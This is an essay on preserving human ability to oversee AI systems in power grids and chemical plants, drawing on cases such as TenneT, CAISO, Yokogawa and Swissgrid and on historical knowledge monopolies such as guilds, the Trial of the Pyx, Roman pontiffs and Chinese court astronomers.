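# Keeping humans able to oversee AI systems that run critical infrastructure

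## What a person needs in order to oversee AI in infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure quickly endangers life or the economy, such as electricity, water, transport, telecommunications and chemical plants. Some of the companies that run these systems now use AI to advise their staff, and a few let it operate equipment directly. The usual safeguard is human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Oversight works only if some of those people understand the job the AI is doing. Societies have lost or restricted access to this kind of understanding many times, in trades unrelated to computing, and the record of how that happened is useful now.

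### One evening's decision in a control room

Each evening, staff at TenneT, the company that runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands, check whether the lines can carry the next day's forecast power flows. One calculation assumes that everything works. The other, called the N-1 test, assumes that any single element, such as a line or a transformer, has failed, because a safe grid has to survive one failure without overloading what is left. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts, and each carries 60. If one fails, the other has to carry 120 and is overloaded.

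Where the grid fails the test, operators can reroute power by changing how lines connect inside a substation, where they meet on metal rails called busbars. Opening the coupler between two busbars splits one junction into two, so the current takes other paths. This is far cheaper than paying power stations to change their output, but the number of possible combinations is enormous. TenneT's GridOptions tool searches these combinations in a part of the 110-kilovolt grid that has nine controllable substations and where demand for solar connections has risen sharply.

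Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, explain the search. The software runs a fast, approximate power-flow calculation for every permitted layout at every time step of the day. It gives each move from one layout to the next a cost, which is a weighted sum of things like line loading and the number of switching actions, and then finds the cheapest path from morning to night. It repeats this with many random sets of weights, since a plan that minimises loading may be a nuisance to carry out, and it keeps 20 to 30 plans that differ from one another. (TenneT calls this AI. The first version is search and optimisation, with no machine learning in it.)

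On one day in the paper, the default layout failed the N-1 test for many hours. An alternative plan, which switched two substations in the morning, removed every overload except in one time step. The operator has to decide whether to use it.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, recorded how operators make such a choice. The operator picks the forecast, reads the default plan and finds the congested hours, then opens a table to see which lines overload and by how much. The operator then looks at the alternatives and checks the line loadings for whichever looks best. A drawing of the substation shows which switches would have to move. The software does not move them, so the operator gives the switching instructions, typically by telephone.

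This decision calls for four things, and an overseer of any AI system in infrastructure needs the same four.

A person overseeing an AI system most obviously needs information about what the system is doing. TenneT runs the optimiser's candidate plans through the commercial simulator its operators already use for other work, so the loadings on the screen do not depend on the optimiser's approximations.

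The operator also needs the competence to judge that information. Viebahn and colleagues found that a new set of plans every day could overwhelm operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they apply it to a real grid. So TenneT gave them a fixed shortlist and updates it less often, perhaps monthly, after going through the new plans with them. This gives operators time to learn the plans, but presumably leaves some better ones unused. All eight of TenneT's senior operators took part in the user study and completed its tasks, but Viebahn and colleagues point out that the test included no poor advice, so it doesn't show whether operators would catch a bad plan.

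Operators may have formal authority to stop a system but not feel able to use it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes operators who do not override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right.

Finally, a person needs to be able to keep the service running after stopping the AI. This matters more in infrastructure than in most other uses of AI. Job applications can wait if the program sorting them is stopped, but a grid has to keep supplying power. TenneT's operators can manage for now because they did this analysis before GridOptions existed and still have their own strategies. An operator who has only ever worked with the tool may not have that fallback, and skills fade when people stop using them.

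### Who oversees, and what each must judge

The operator on shift is the overseer closest to the equipment. Above the operator are the company that owns the system, the regulator that supervises the company, and the legislature that gives the regulator its powers. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar hierarchy, taken from accident research. They distinguish correcting single outputs in real time from watching how a system behaves over days or weeks.

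An operator has to judge whether a particular recommendation or action is safe under current conditions. The owner has to assess, over months, whether the tool still performs after the grid or plant has changed, whether the supplier's claims are accurate, and how many employees could do the work without it. A company can be quite good at judging individual actions and still be unable to answer these longer-term questions.

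The regulator must judge whether the owner's answers are true without relying on the company it supervises, so it needs its own technical staff, tools and data. New York's audit of utilities' use of AI cited a risk in "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

Legislators have to judge how much risk the public should carry, what the regulator must be able to forbid, and whether it has the staff to know when to forbid it. They can do this without reading load-flow tables.

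The four needs apply at every level, and a gap at one level can undo oversight at the others. For example, a regulator may have the legal power to order an AI system switched off when the owner no longer employs anyone who can run the service by hand. The regulator would probably never give that order, because it would cut off the customers the regulator exists to protect.

### Where AI sits in a control system

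The hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment go by the name of operational technology, to set them apart from office computing. Most of it comes in layers. At the bottom, sensors measure a level, a pressure or a voltage, and actuators such as valves and circuit breakers change something. Local controllers connect the two. The commonest sort, the PID controller, compares a measurement with its target over and over and moves the actuator accordingly:

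output = K₁ × (error now) + K₂ × (error added up over time) + K₃ × (how fast the error is changing)

Engineers tune the three constants. An experienced technician can look at such a controller and say why it opened the valve.

Supervisory software gathers readings from the local controllers, runs the operators' displays, raises alarms and sends the controllers new targets. In a chemical plant, this software is usually part of a distributed control system. Many plants add advanced process control, which uses a model of the process to adjust several settings together. Power grids and waterworks use similar systems spread over long distances.

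Engineers keep safety shutdown systems separate from the control layers, ideally with their own sensors, logic and valves, so that a fault in those layers cannot disable them. These systems bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, and they do not optimise anything. Protective relays do a related job on a grid by disconnecting a faulty line.

AI can enter a control system at several points. GridOptions sits beside the supervisory layer, where it reads forecasts and grid models but cannot operate breakers. Other systems send commands through the supervisory layer or set the valves themselves. The shutdown system matters most for these systems, because it limits the damage from a bad command whether or not anyone understands why the AI issued it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) cites a 2024 technical report from the international standards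 bodies that covers the use of non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. This arrangement is good, but a shutdown system responds only to dangers that somebody foresaw and set a limit for, and all it can do is stop the process. Stopping makes a rubber plant safe, but stopping a water system leaves a city without water.

### Advisory AI in late 2026

Advisory AI recommends an action that a person then takes or rejects. Closed-loop AI changes the equipment's settings itself, without a person approving each change. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four modes. One, in which a human must approve the action before it happens, corresponds to advisory use. Two are closed-loop modes in which the system acts alone, one with a supervisor who can interrupt it and one without. In the fourth, people set goals and limits, which can accompany either advisory or closed-loop use.

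GridOptions is still advisory. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes its help as one-way, since the tool recommends plans but operators cannot yet steer its search. Viebahn and colleagues report that relatively simple plans from the tool often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found related tools for optimising grid layout partly developed and in operation at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, though it considered the technology to be at an early stage.

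The largest advisory use of generative AI described in any detail is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Every day, power plants and line owners send CAISO more than 500 requests for generation outages and 200 for transmission outages. Reviewing them takes analysts about 40 hours in total, or about three and a half minutes per request. In July 2025, operators were still testing the outage management tool's four agents one at a time because AI systems can hallucinate, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*.

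A year later the tool, which OATI built with CAISO, was in production. Khuhro, an OATI executive, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that each night it goes through more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes and flags anomalies before the reviewers start work. Another agent answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and a third monitors critical outages as conditions change. The reviewers see the evidence and make the final decisions.

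Reviewers also begin each morning from a list that software has already sorted. When people lean heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to oversee the system as if it were acting on its own. That seems right for this kind of tool. A reviewer can easily overrule a flag, so the greater concern is a request that the software failed to flag.

Several better-known systems have not reached a working control room. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes agents, coordinated by large language models, that answer an operator's questions in plain language. To guard against invented numbers, the agents take every numerical result from established engineering software. Researchers have tested the system on standard model grids with language models from 2025, and the laboratory reports no use on a live grid. In July 2026, the German research organisation Fraunhofer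 was running its GridCompanion assistant in its own control-systems laboratory (VDE dialog, *Grid operations*, 2026). *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) offers a reference implementation and a benchmark for transmission control rooms. PJM, one of the largest grid operators in the United States, held its first summit on applying AI only in October 2026 (Khan, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, 2026).

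Railways look much the same. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes human dispatchers with software support, while researchers use simulations to test learning systems that reroute trains.

### Closed-loop AI in late 2026

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a distillation column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Two valves have to keep the liquid level steady despite disturbances from the weather, while the column uses as much waste heat as possible. Neither PID controllers nor advanced process control could manage this, so operators set the valves by hand.

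The control company Yokogawa and the plant's owner, then JSR and now ENEOS Materials, gave the job to a reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error to maximise a score that its designers choose. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the system first practised on a simulator of the plant, then proposed valve positions that operators typed in, and only then controlled the real valves, for 35 days from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) announced the result as a world first. After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for most of a year, and Yokogawa (2023) reported that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system, which used 40 percent less steam than manual control. It is now a routine part of the plant's operation.

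A member of the plant's staff recalls that operators called several times during the 35 days to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI. It was using the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators had information and enough competence to be uneasy, but they were unsure whether they had the authority to stop it.

The plant's staff say they weren't worried, because the plant has safety instrumentation and they can always stop the AI and return to normal operation. But normal operation meant that experienced people adjusted those two valves by hand, so the fallback depends on how well operators remember a task they no longer do. In a 2023 statement welcoming the system, ENEOS Materials' head of production technology listed the retirement of experienced personnel among the industry's severe challenges.

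Yokogawa has since installed several coordinated agents of the same type at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They control acid gas removal and work through the existing control system so that its safety functions stay in place. Yokogawa (2025) reported early results of 10 to 15 percent lower amine and steam use and much less manual intervention. The installation was still under detailed evaluation in October 2025.

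Switzerland has come closest to having AI run a national grid. Generation and consumption must match at every moment to keep the frequency at 50 hertz, and when they don't, the grid company, Swissgrid, activates reserves called control energy. Swissgrid first gave its operators a tool that only advised them. They hardly used it, partly because it took too much time, and the company brought interns into the control centre to raise the usage rate (Swissgrid, 2026). Between January and May 2025, it turned the tool into an autopilot that decides what control energy the grid needs, picks the cheapest offers and activates them. The operators regularly check the results. On its project page, *Optimizer Autopilot*, Swissgrid still calls the system's use so far a pilot application, and it plans further automation on the same base.

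Time pressure explains much of this difference between Switzerland and the Netherlands. TenneT's planners can wait an hour for an answer about tomorrow. Koster and colleagues found in TenneT's control room that forecasts become more certain as real time approaches, but the time to act on them shrinks. Close to real time, a person who must approve each step becomes the bottleneck, which makes it tempting to remove the approval. Swissgrid says real-time operation is too complex for its staff to analyse. If so, they can check whether the grid stayed balanced and what it cost, but they can hardly tell whether the autopilot is choosing well at the moment it chooses.

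### Two ways to lose the ability to oversee

Expertise can be lost through deliberate restriction or through drift. In deliberate restriction, people keep knowledge from others through secrecy, exclusion from training or law, as guilds, priesthoods and colonial administrations did, usually because the knowledge brought them income or power. Drift is unintended. A skill falls out of use, recruitment dries up, or a company buys in a service and lets its own engineers go. Both end in a knowledge monopoly, where one group can do or judge the work and others cannot readily learn how. The remedies differ because withheld knowledge still exists, and a law, a rival or a defector can bring it out. After drift there may be nobody left to ask, and people have to rebuild the skill through practice. Most of the loss described above looks like drift. ENEOS Materials' production-technology chief spoke of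 experienced personnel retiring in the petrochemical industry, and Khuhro describes grid operators who often have less institutional experience to draw on than their predecessors had. An AI supplier that keeps the workings of its system secret adds deliberate restriction to this drift.

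## How guilds kept craft secrets and how outsiders tested their work

For several centuries from about 1200, anyone who wanted to practise a craft independently in most European towns needed a licence from a guild, an association of the masters in one trade, who ran workshops and employed others. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) describes the bargain behind this system, in which rulers gave the masters the sole right to the trade in return for some of the profits. The restriction was deliberate and the courts backed it, but craft knowledge still leaked more than the guilds wanted.

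### How a guild kept its knowledge inside

Guilds limited who could learn a craft. A boy usually spent years as an apprentice, and often more years as a journeyman, a trained worker whom masters hired by the day, before he could apply to become a master. The guild could restrict entry at any stage. Seventeenth-century Paris had half a million people and allowed at most 72 master clockmakers. The city's grocers had earlier charged a journeyman about nine years' wages to become a master. Most guilds turned away women, Jews and migrants, however much they could pay.

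In bad times a guild could stop taking apprentices altogether. Francesca Trivellato's chapter in Epstein and Prak's *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (2008) describes how three Venetian guilds of bead and mirror makers did this for ten years in the 1670s. The glassblowers of Murano, the island where Venice made its glass, took no apprentices from 1685 to 1690.

Apprentices promised to keep their master's secrets. Epstein (1998), in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, quotes the London oath, "his said master faithfully his secrets keep". The secrets belonged to the master, who might also hide them from other guild members. London's wire-drawers agreed that guild officers could not enter the workroom of a member they competed with. Murano glassmakers wrote their recipes in private books, which were valuable enough to form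 part of a daughter's dowry.

Craftsmen could also leave and take their secrets with them. Venice moved its glass kilns to Murano in 1291, officially to reduce the risk of fire. Interesting Thing of the Day, a popular website, suggests that the government wanted to keep watch on the glassmakers. It dates an edict against their leaving to 1295, but that date needs better support. The policy itself isn't in doubt, since Trivellato describes severe punishments for taking glassmaking skills or raw materials abroad, though she adds that they often failed. In the 1630s a Murano glassmaker went to England for five to ten times his Venetian earnings. Jean-Baptiste Colbert, the French minister, attracted others to Paris in 1665 and 1666. By 1688 the French had a way of casting large mirrors that Murano did not adopt until the nineteenth century.

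Finally, the guild's own wardens inspected the work, but they saw little of it. When London was approaching half a million inhabitants, the Coopers, who made barrels, visited at most 30 workplaces every three months. Epstein points out that inspectors could judge only the finished article, so a master could change his methods without their knowing. According to Ogilvie, inspectors had little reason to learn to spot more than superficial faults, such as the wrong size, and the penalties were too mild to deter anyone. One German cloth inspector, who was inspecting his colleagues, complained in 1660 that "when one says anything about it, one incurs great enmity".

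### What the town and the customer could not judge

A town council that wanted to understand a craft had to ask the craftsmen. In 1574 the council of Memmingen, in southern Germany, interviewed four linen masters about bleaching and found that their closely guarded methods differed enormously. Without a bleacher of its own, the council presumably had no good way to tell which master was right.

Customers could look for the guild's seal, but a guild could withhold it over price as well as quality. In 1661 a German guild refused to seal Jacob Zeyher's cloth both because it was terrible and because he sold it so cheaply that it hurt the guild. Zeyher replied that his customers in Offenburg wanted it like that. A stranger looking at unsealed cloth couldn't know whether the guild objected to the weaving or the price. It was also hard to work out a fair price, because the people who might have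 undercut the guild were breaking the law.

Buyers could still judge goods for themselves. Wholesale merchants inspected cloth when they bought it, and Epstein notes that shops in one trade often stood in the same street, where people could compare goods and prices. Comparison works for things that people buy often and can handle, but it works badly for a service that someone needs urgently, perhaps only once, and cannot watch.

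### The Chamberlen forceps

In the first half of the seventeenth century, a member of the Chamberlen family, medical practitioners in England, invented forceps that could grip a baby's head and draw it out when labour had stalled. The family used them secretly for three or four generations, according to Donaldson's *Some Observations on the Use of Obstetrical Forceps* (1912). Meanwhile, other practitioners commonly delivered babies with hooks fastened in the child's head. According to White's *The Obstetrical Forceps*, forceps came into wider use in the first half of the eighteenth century, after two other men, Chapman and Gifford, introduced an instrument.

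The Chamberlens tried to sell their method. According to Phillips's *Men-Midwives of the past*, Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris in 1670 and demonstrated it on a patient of François Mauriceau, the leading obstetrician of the day. The patient, a very small woman with rickets, died when the attempt ruptured her uterus, and Chamberlen quickly left France. Long afterwards, the occupant of an old Chamberlen house in Essex found several of the instruments hidden beyond a trapdoor in a closet. A petition to the House of Commons was with them, according to a letter in Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery*. It lamented the deaths that ignorant midwives caused and hinted that the family would reveal its method for money.

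A buyer couldn't value the Chamberlens' secret until he had seen it, and once he had seen it he no longer needed to pay. A single trial on a desperately hard case didn't help him much either. Nobody can say how many women and children died because the family kept the forceps secret for so long, and forceps also do harm in untrained hands. But the Chamberlens collected the fees while women who had never met them suffered because of the secrecy. Phillips writes that the family will never be forgiven for it.

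### Did guilds spread skill or hoard it?

The Chamberlens were a family, and a guild at least taught people from outside the family. Historians disagree about how much good that did.

Epstein's case rests on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and never fully write down. A master spent time and materials teaching a beginner, and recovered the cost later by paying the half-trained apprentice less than the market wage. A rival who had trained nobody could lure that apprentice away with higher pay. The master could also cheat, by using the apprentice as cheap labour and teaching him nothing. Guilds punished both kinds of cheating, backed by compulsory membership and boycotts, which made it worthwhile to train a stranger's son. Skills then spread as journeymen and masters moved between towns, despite their oaths. Epstein cites an estimate that labour productivity in high-quality woollens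 under guild control rose by about 240 percent between the late thirteenth and the seventeenth centuries.

Ogilvie thinks guilds mainly enriched their members by keeping competitors out. For her book *The European Guilds* (2019), she collected 17,384 observations from 23 societies, and her *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds* gives the main results. Some 60 percent of Italian guilds required no training. Where guilds ran apprenticeships, a third to a half of the apprentices dropped out. She adds in a 2014 article that fewer than a tenth of new masters among the ribbon-makers of Rouen had served a guild apprenticeship, while over half were untrained sons of masters. Women and Jews whom the guilds excluded often worked just as well, which is why guilds targeted them. She also finds that economies grew fastest where guilds were weakest, in places such as Holland and England, though she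 grants that this doesn't prove guilds caused the slower growth elsewhere.

Some of the facts fit either account. In London, many apprentices left early by agreement with their masters, and by one calculation 22 percent of those who did not finish had moved to another master, so a high dropout rate doesn't necessarily mean the training was bad. But the Rouen figures are hard to reconcile with a guild that existed to teach.

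The two historians disagree less about inspection than their reputations suggest. Epstein thought that merchants or city authorities could vouch for goods as well as guilds could, and that workshop searches were rather unusual. The claim that guilds were poor judges of their own members' work, which matters most for oversight, is therefore also the least disputed.

### How many masters an apprentice can learn from

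De la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr (2018) model the training argument in *Clans, Guilds, and Markets*. Each master has a production cost, and a lower cost means a better technique. Costs follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/k, where k measures the knowledge in the trade. An apprentice can't tell in advance which masters are good, so he learns from m masters and keeps the best technique he finds.

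To take invented numbers, suppose the average cost is 12. The better of two masters chosen at random then has an average cost of 6, and the best of three has an average cost of 4. In general the average falls to 1/(mk). The apprentice also tries an idea of his own and keeps it if it beats what he learned. The quality of such ideas depends on a number ν, and knowledge in the next generation comes to

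k′ = (m + ν) × k

If an apprentice has one master (m = 1) and there are no new ideas (ν = 0), nothing improves. More masters help, but only if they know different things. In a clan, a boy may learn from several uncles, but the same elders taught all of them, so a second uncle can teach him little that the first didn't.

Somebody also has to make the masters teach. Parents do it out of love, and a clan punishes a relative who cheats. A guild can discipline masters from many families, but it also keeps apprentice numbers down to protect its members' incomes. Courts can enforce the contracts without that drawback, provided the state is strong enough. De la Croix and his co-authors calculated growth under each arrangement:

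| Arrangement | Masters per apprentice | Productivity growth per 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 1.00 | 0.29% |
| Clan | 1.06 | 0.30% |
| Guild | 1.06 | 2.14% |
| Open market with courts | 1.08 | 2.87% |

The cost of training was set so that the clan and the guild would have the same number of masters per apprentice, so the whole gap between those two rows comes from how varied the masters' knowledge is. These results depend on assumed values, and nobody has direct historical figures for masters per apprentice. Still, the logic partly supports each historian, since guilds help where the alternative is a clan but hold things back once courts can do the guilds' job.

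The model overstates how widely guilds shared knowledge, because it treats a guild as all the masters in a trade, wherever they live, and so leaves out the barriers that local secrecy put between towns. An effective oath or travel ban would bring a guild's results closer to the clan's in the table. Control-room staff who all learn from one supplier's courses may be in a similar position, since their many teachers all teach the same body of knowledge.

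### The Trial of the Pyx

Guilds judged their own members badly, so buyers did better when outsiders judged the work. Merchants, towns and states all ran their own inspections. England's best-known outside test is the testing of its coins. The Goldsmiths' Company's *Chancellor receives positive Verdict at Mansion House* (2026) dates the first such test to 1248.

A mint can cheat by putting slightly less gold or silver into each coin and keeping the difference, and a shopkeeper will hardly notice. The Trial of the Pyx guards against this by having goldsmiths test a sample of the mint's coins.

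The sample is one coin from every batch of each denomination. Mint officials bring these coins to the goldsmiths in chests called pyxes, which give the trial its name. According to CoinsBlog's *Largest coin in the Royal Mint's history passes Trial of the Pyx* (2022), the coins are counted and weighed at the opening session, and some go to the Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office, which has three months to examine them. The assayers measure how much of each metal the coins contain, using a trial plate as their benchmark, and also check weight and size.

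No mint can strike every coin exactly alike, so the law sets limits. Suppose, with invented figures, that a coin should weigh 8 grams and may be 0.05 grams over or under. A coin of 7.96 grams passes and one of 7.94 fails. A dishonest mint might make every coin 0.04 grams light, and each would still pass. Weighing a thousand coins together would expose this, because 40 grams would be missing, whereas honest errors would mostly cancel out.

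A jury under oath gives the verdict. According to *Trial of the Pyx Verdict 2014* (2014), that year's jurors took their oath before the Queen's Remembrancer, a senior court official, on 4 February and delivered their verdict on 2 May. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, as Master of the Mint, is accountable for the result. The mint passed again in May 2026, in a trial of 7,838 coins.

The arrangement suits its purpose because goldsmiths know metal and don't run the mint, unlike the cloth inspector, who had to live with the colleagues he criticised. Everything they need to measure is in the coin, so the mint can fail the test even if it keeps its furnaces and presses secret. The weak spot is the sample, because a mint that could choose which coins went into the chest could cheat on all the others.

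Hallmarking uses the same skill on gold and silver goods. An assay office tests the metal and stamps the piece, so a buyer who can't assay a spoon can read the mark instead. Here the trade is closer to judging itself, but another assayer can check the purity. The mark doesn't cover how well the spoon is made.

### Infrastructure work that no one can assay

Outsiders can test some of what infrastructure produces, as they can test a coin, without knowing how it was made. A laboratory can test tap water for lead, and anyone with a suitable meter can check that the grid is running at 50 hertz.

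Much of the work that AI is taking on has no such test. Planning for failures is the clearest example. A grid that had no blackout last month may have been one broken line away from one each evening, and customers' meters would look the same. Nobody learns from ordinary service whether protective relays are set correctly or whether the plan for restarting a dead grid is right. Putting off maintenance can look like a saving for years. The choices of Swissgrid's autopilot and the outage requests that CAISO's software fails to flag are just as hard to judge from results alone.

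Sampling is also less reliable for AI controllers than for coins. Suppose a controller makes a dangerous mistake on one day in a thousand, an invented figure. A 35-day trial, the length of Yokogawa's first at the Yokkaichi plant, would pass without a mistake about 97 times in 100. One coin is good evidence about the rest of its batch because the coins are nearly identical, but a controller's performance on ordinary days is poor evidence of how it will behave in a storm, and a software update may make even that evidence out of date. A tester therefore has to examine how the system reaches its decisions, put it through simulated emergencies, or redo the analysis independently. That requires access to models and operating data, which goldsmiths did not need from the mint to test its coins.

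## How priests and court astronomers controlled law and the calendar

A guild's secrets mattered mostly to its rivals and customers, but other groups have held knowledge that a whole state depended on. The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis called these cases monopolies of knowledge. In *Minerva's Owl*, Innis (1947) argued that a complicated script tends to become the property of a special class. Writing on clay in Mesopotamia took long training, and the temples, as the centres of the cities, gained enormous influence. In his account, such monopolies grow rigid and lose touch with ordinary speech, until people from the margins break them with a new technique, generally by force. Innis covered the period from clay tablets to radio in a single address, so he offers a pattern to look for more than a finding. Rome and China both left good enough records to check for this pattern. In both,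 outsiders and force appear when the monopoly breaks, though a stolen book and the length of a shadow also mattered a good deal.

### Rome's extra month

The Roman year had 355 days, about ten too few. To keep the festivals in season, the Romans were supposed to add a month of 22 or 23 days late in February every second year. Four years then came to (4 × 355) + 22 + 23 = 1,465 days, four more than in four solar years, so even a carefully kept calendar drifted by a day a year. According to Färber, in *Zeit ist Geld* ("Time Is Money"), a law of 191 BC dealt with this by letting the pontiffs, the college of priests who supervised the state religion, decide when to add the month. Several of the pontiffs were also leading politicians.

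Roman magistrates served for a year, so adding an extra month kept them in office about three weeks longer, and leaving it out ended their terms sooner. Censorinus, in *De Die Natali* (AD 238, translated 1900), accuses most of the pontiffs of adding or omitting the month out of friendship or resentment. He says their decisions also brought gains or losses to tax farmers, who paid the state a fixed sum for the right to collect its revenues.

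A five-year contract normally covered about 62 months, so Färber calculates that one month more or less changed the tax farmers' takings by 1.6 percent, which seems too little to justify lobbying. But if the firms paid the state in yearly instalments, as he thinks they did, a month changed that year's takings by about a twelfth. Only later writers accuse the tax farmers, and Färber calls the accusation no more than plausible.

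The evidence about politicians is better because some of it is contemporary. According to the online chronology Attalus, the tribune Curio proposed an extra month in 50 BC but failed to get it. Cicero was then governing Cilicia, in what is now southern Turkey, and wanted to go home, so he kept writing to Rome to ask that nobody lengthen his year. Romans usually dated letters written in late February by counting the days left until 1 March. Cicero didn't know whether an extra month would come first, so he counted to a festival on 23 February instead. Plutarch, in *Plutarch's Lives* (translated 1919), writes that only the priests knew the proper time, and that they would surprise everybody by suddenly inserting the month.

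The Roman calendar slipped so far that harvest festivals no longer fell in summer, and eclipses show the size of the error. *Calendarium*, an article in Smith's dictionary of antiquities, compares the dates Roman historians gave for eclipses with the dates astronomers calculate. The Romans dated one solar eclipse to 11 July, but it happened on 14 March 190 BC, so their calendar was about four months ahead of the sun. In 168 BC it was about two and a half months ahead. By Attalus's reckoning, the gap was about seven weeks when Caesar invaded Italy, and three more years of 355 days brought it to 80 days by the start of 46 BC.

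The worst of these gaps, in 190 BC, may have come from neglect or superstition, since the late Roman writer Macrobius mentions a time when superstition stopped the insertion of extra months altogether. It can't have come from abuse of the law of 191 BC, which gave the pontiffs their discretion, because it must have built up before then. After 191 BC, ordinary Romans couldn't tell carelessness from favouritism, because there was no fixed rule for when an extra month was due.

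### A stolen book, a public teacher and a fixed rule

The pontiffs also controlled the law. Rome put its basic statutes, the Twelve Tables, on public display around 450 BC, but a citizen who wanted to sue also needed the right solemn form of words and a day on which the courts could sit, and he had to ask a priest for both. The jurist Pomponius, in an extract in *The Digest of Justinian* (Munro's translation, 1904), says that the college of pontiffs kept the interpretation of the statutes and the conduct of lawsuits to itself for about a hundred years.

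Around 304 BC Gnaeus Flavius, a freed slave's son who worked as secretary to the statesman Appius Claudius, took the book of legal forms and made it public. Livy, in *Ab urbe condita* (translated 1912), adds that Flavius posted the court days on whitened boards in the Forum. Voters elected him aedile, a fairly senior magistrate, and most of the nobles took off their gold rings in indignation. Some of this may be legend. Cicero's friend Atticus already doubted the story, and Oxford University Press's *Biographies* of the Roman jurists notes that scholars still argue over what "publication" meant and how far Appius was involved.

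In 300 BC two tribunes proposed to double the college from four pontiffs to eight by adding four plebeians, citizens from outside the old patrician families. The patricians objected that the matter concerned the gods more than themselves. Livy says the tribunes aimed the proposal at leading plebeians who had already been consuls and lacked only a priesthood. Plebeians had sat in the college for over a century by the time the pontiffs gained control of the extra month, but the college still misused its power. The reform had shared the privilege among more families without giving anyone outside the college a way to check its power.

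Teaching did more to weaken the priests' control of the law. According to Pomponius, Tiberius Coruncanius, who became the first plebeian chief pontiff in 254 or 253 BC, was also the first to profess the law publicly. Earlier experts had answered legal questions but had not trained people who wanted to learn. According to an Oxford University Press publication, Coruncanius plausibly let students and members of the public attend while he gave legal advice.

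Flavius's book contained the forms, but a reader still had to know which one fitted his case. Pomponius writes that in the first century BC Servius Sulpicius, one of the best advocates in Rome, asked the jurist Quintus Mucius twice about a friend's case and didn't understand the answer either time. Mucius told him that it was disgraceful for a patrician and an advocate not to know the law he worked with. Servius was stung. He studied under two of Mucius's pupils and had written nearly 180 books by the time he died. Two and a half centuries earlier, he would probably have had to join the college to learn as much.

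None of this changed how the pontiffs handled the extra month. Flavius could publish the court days because somebody had already fixed them, but the pontiffs had no rule for adding the month that anyone could publish.

Julius Caesar, who was chief pontiff and had by then won a civil war, reformed the Roman calendar with help from the best mathematicians he could find. According to Censorinus, he brought it back into season by extending 46 BC to 445 days, adding a 23-day month in February and another 67 days between November and December to the usual 355. Dio, in *Roman History*, rejects some writers' claim that Caesar added even more. From 45 BC the year had 365 days, with one more every fourth year, so anyone who could count could work out the date of a festival ten years ahead.

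The priests still got the leap years wrong. Romans counted both ends of an interval, so the priests took "every fourth year" to mean every third, and by 8 BC they had added three leap days too many. The emperor Augustus then stopped leap days for twelve years. The error had lasted more than thirty years, although anyone could have found it by arithmetic. But people could at least prove the error and measure it, which nobody could do when the pontiffs were free to adjust the calendar as they chose.

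### The eclipse contests in Beijing

In China the calendar belonged to the emperor, and a state Astronomical Bureau calculated it. The Bureau also predicted eclipses and chose lucky times and places for official rituals. The Ming dynasty (1368-1644) restricted private study of astronomy, so the Bureau had few informed critics outside its own staff, though it had some within it. *Revisiting the Calendar Case (1664-1669)* (Jami, 2015) reports that descendants of Persian astronomers recruited by the Mongols staffed the Bureau's Muslim Section, which made its own predictions using methods different from the Chinese ones.

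Formulas for the sun and moon go out of date if nobody corrects them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a formula makes the average lunar month one second too long. Nobody would notice for decades, but after 250 years, or about 3,090 months, the predicted new moon would be some 50 minutes late, and people could see an eclipse start before its predicted time. The Ming calendar had gone more than 250 years without major revision, according to The World of Chinese's *Astronomy Domine* (2018).

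The solar eclipse of 21 June 1629 tested three methods of prediction in Beijing: the Bureau's Chinese method, the Muslim method, and the European method brought by the Jesuits, who were Catholic missionaries. Xu Guangqi, an official at the Ministry of Rites whom the Jesuits had converted, reported the predictions. He wrote in a memorial to the throne, included in Cheung and Neather's *Xu Guangqi (1562–1633)*, that the emperor had approved a reform of the calendar because the official prediction had failed.

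Xu was hardly neutral, but modern astronomers can check the predictions he reported. Di Serego Alighieri and Corsi (2020), in *The Eclipse of 21 June 1629 in Beijing*, compared them with NASA's reconstruction of the eclipse and concluded that the Jesuits had been the most accurate. They present this as a correction of current opinion, so even eclipse predictions are harder to judge than they seem.

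The Jesuits did not always win. Their prediction for the eclipse of 29 March 1634 was much worse than the Bureau's and that of Wei Wenkui, who had proposed his own system. Liang Li reports this in an abstract for the history-of-science congress iCHSTM (2013), citing an early version of the reformers' astronomical compendium that survives in Korea. Somebody deliberately left the eclipse out of the later version, so an emperor who relied on that version would have overestimated the Jesuits' record.

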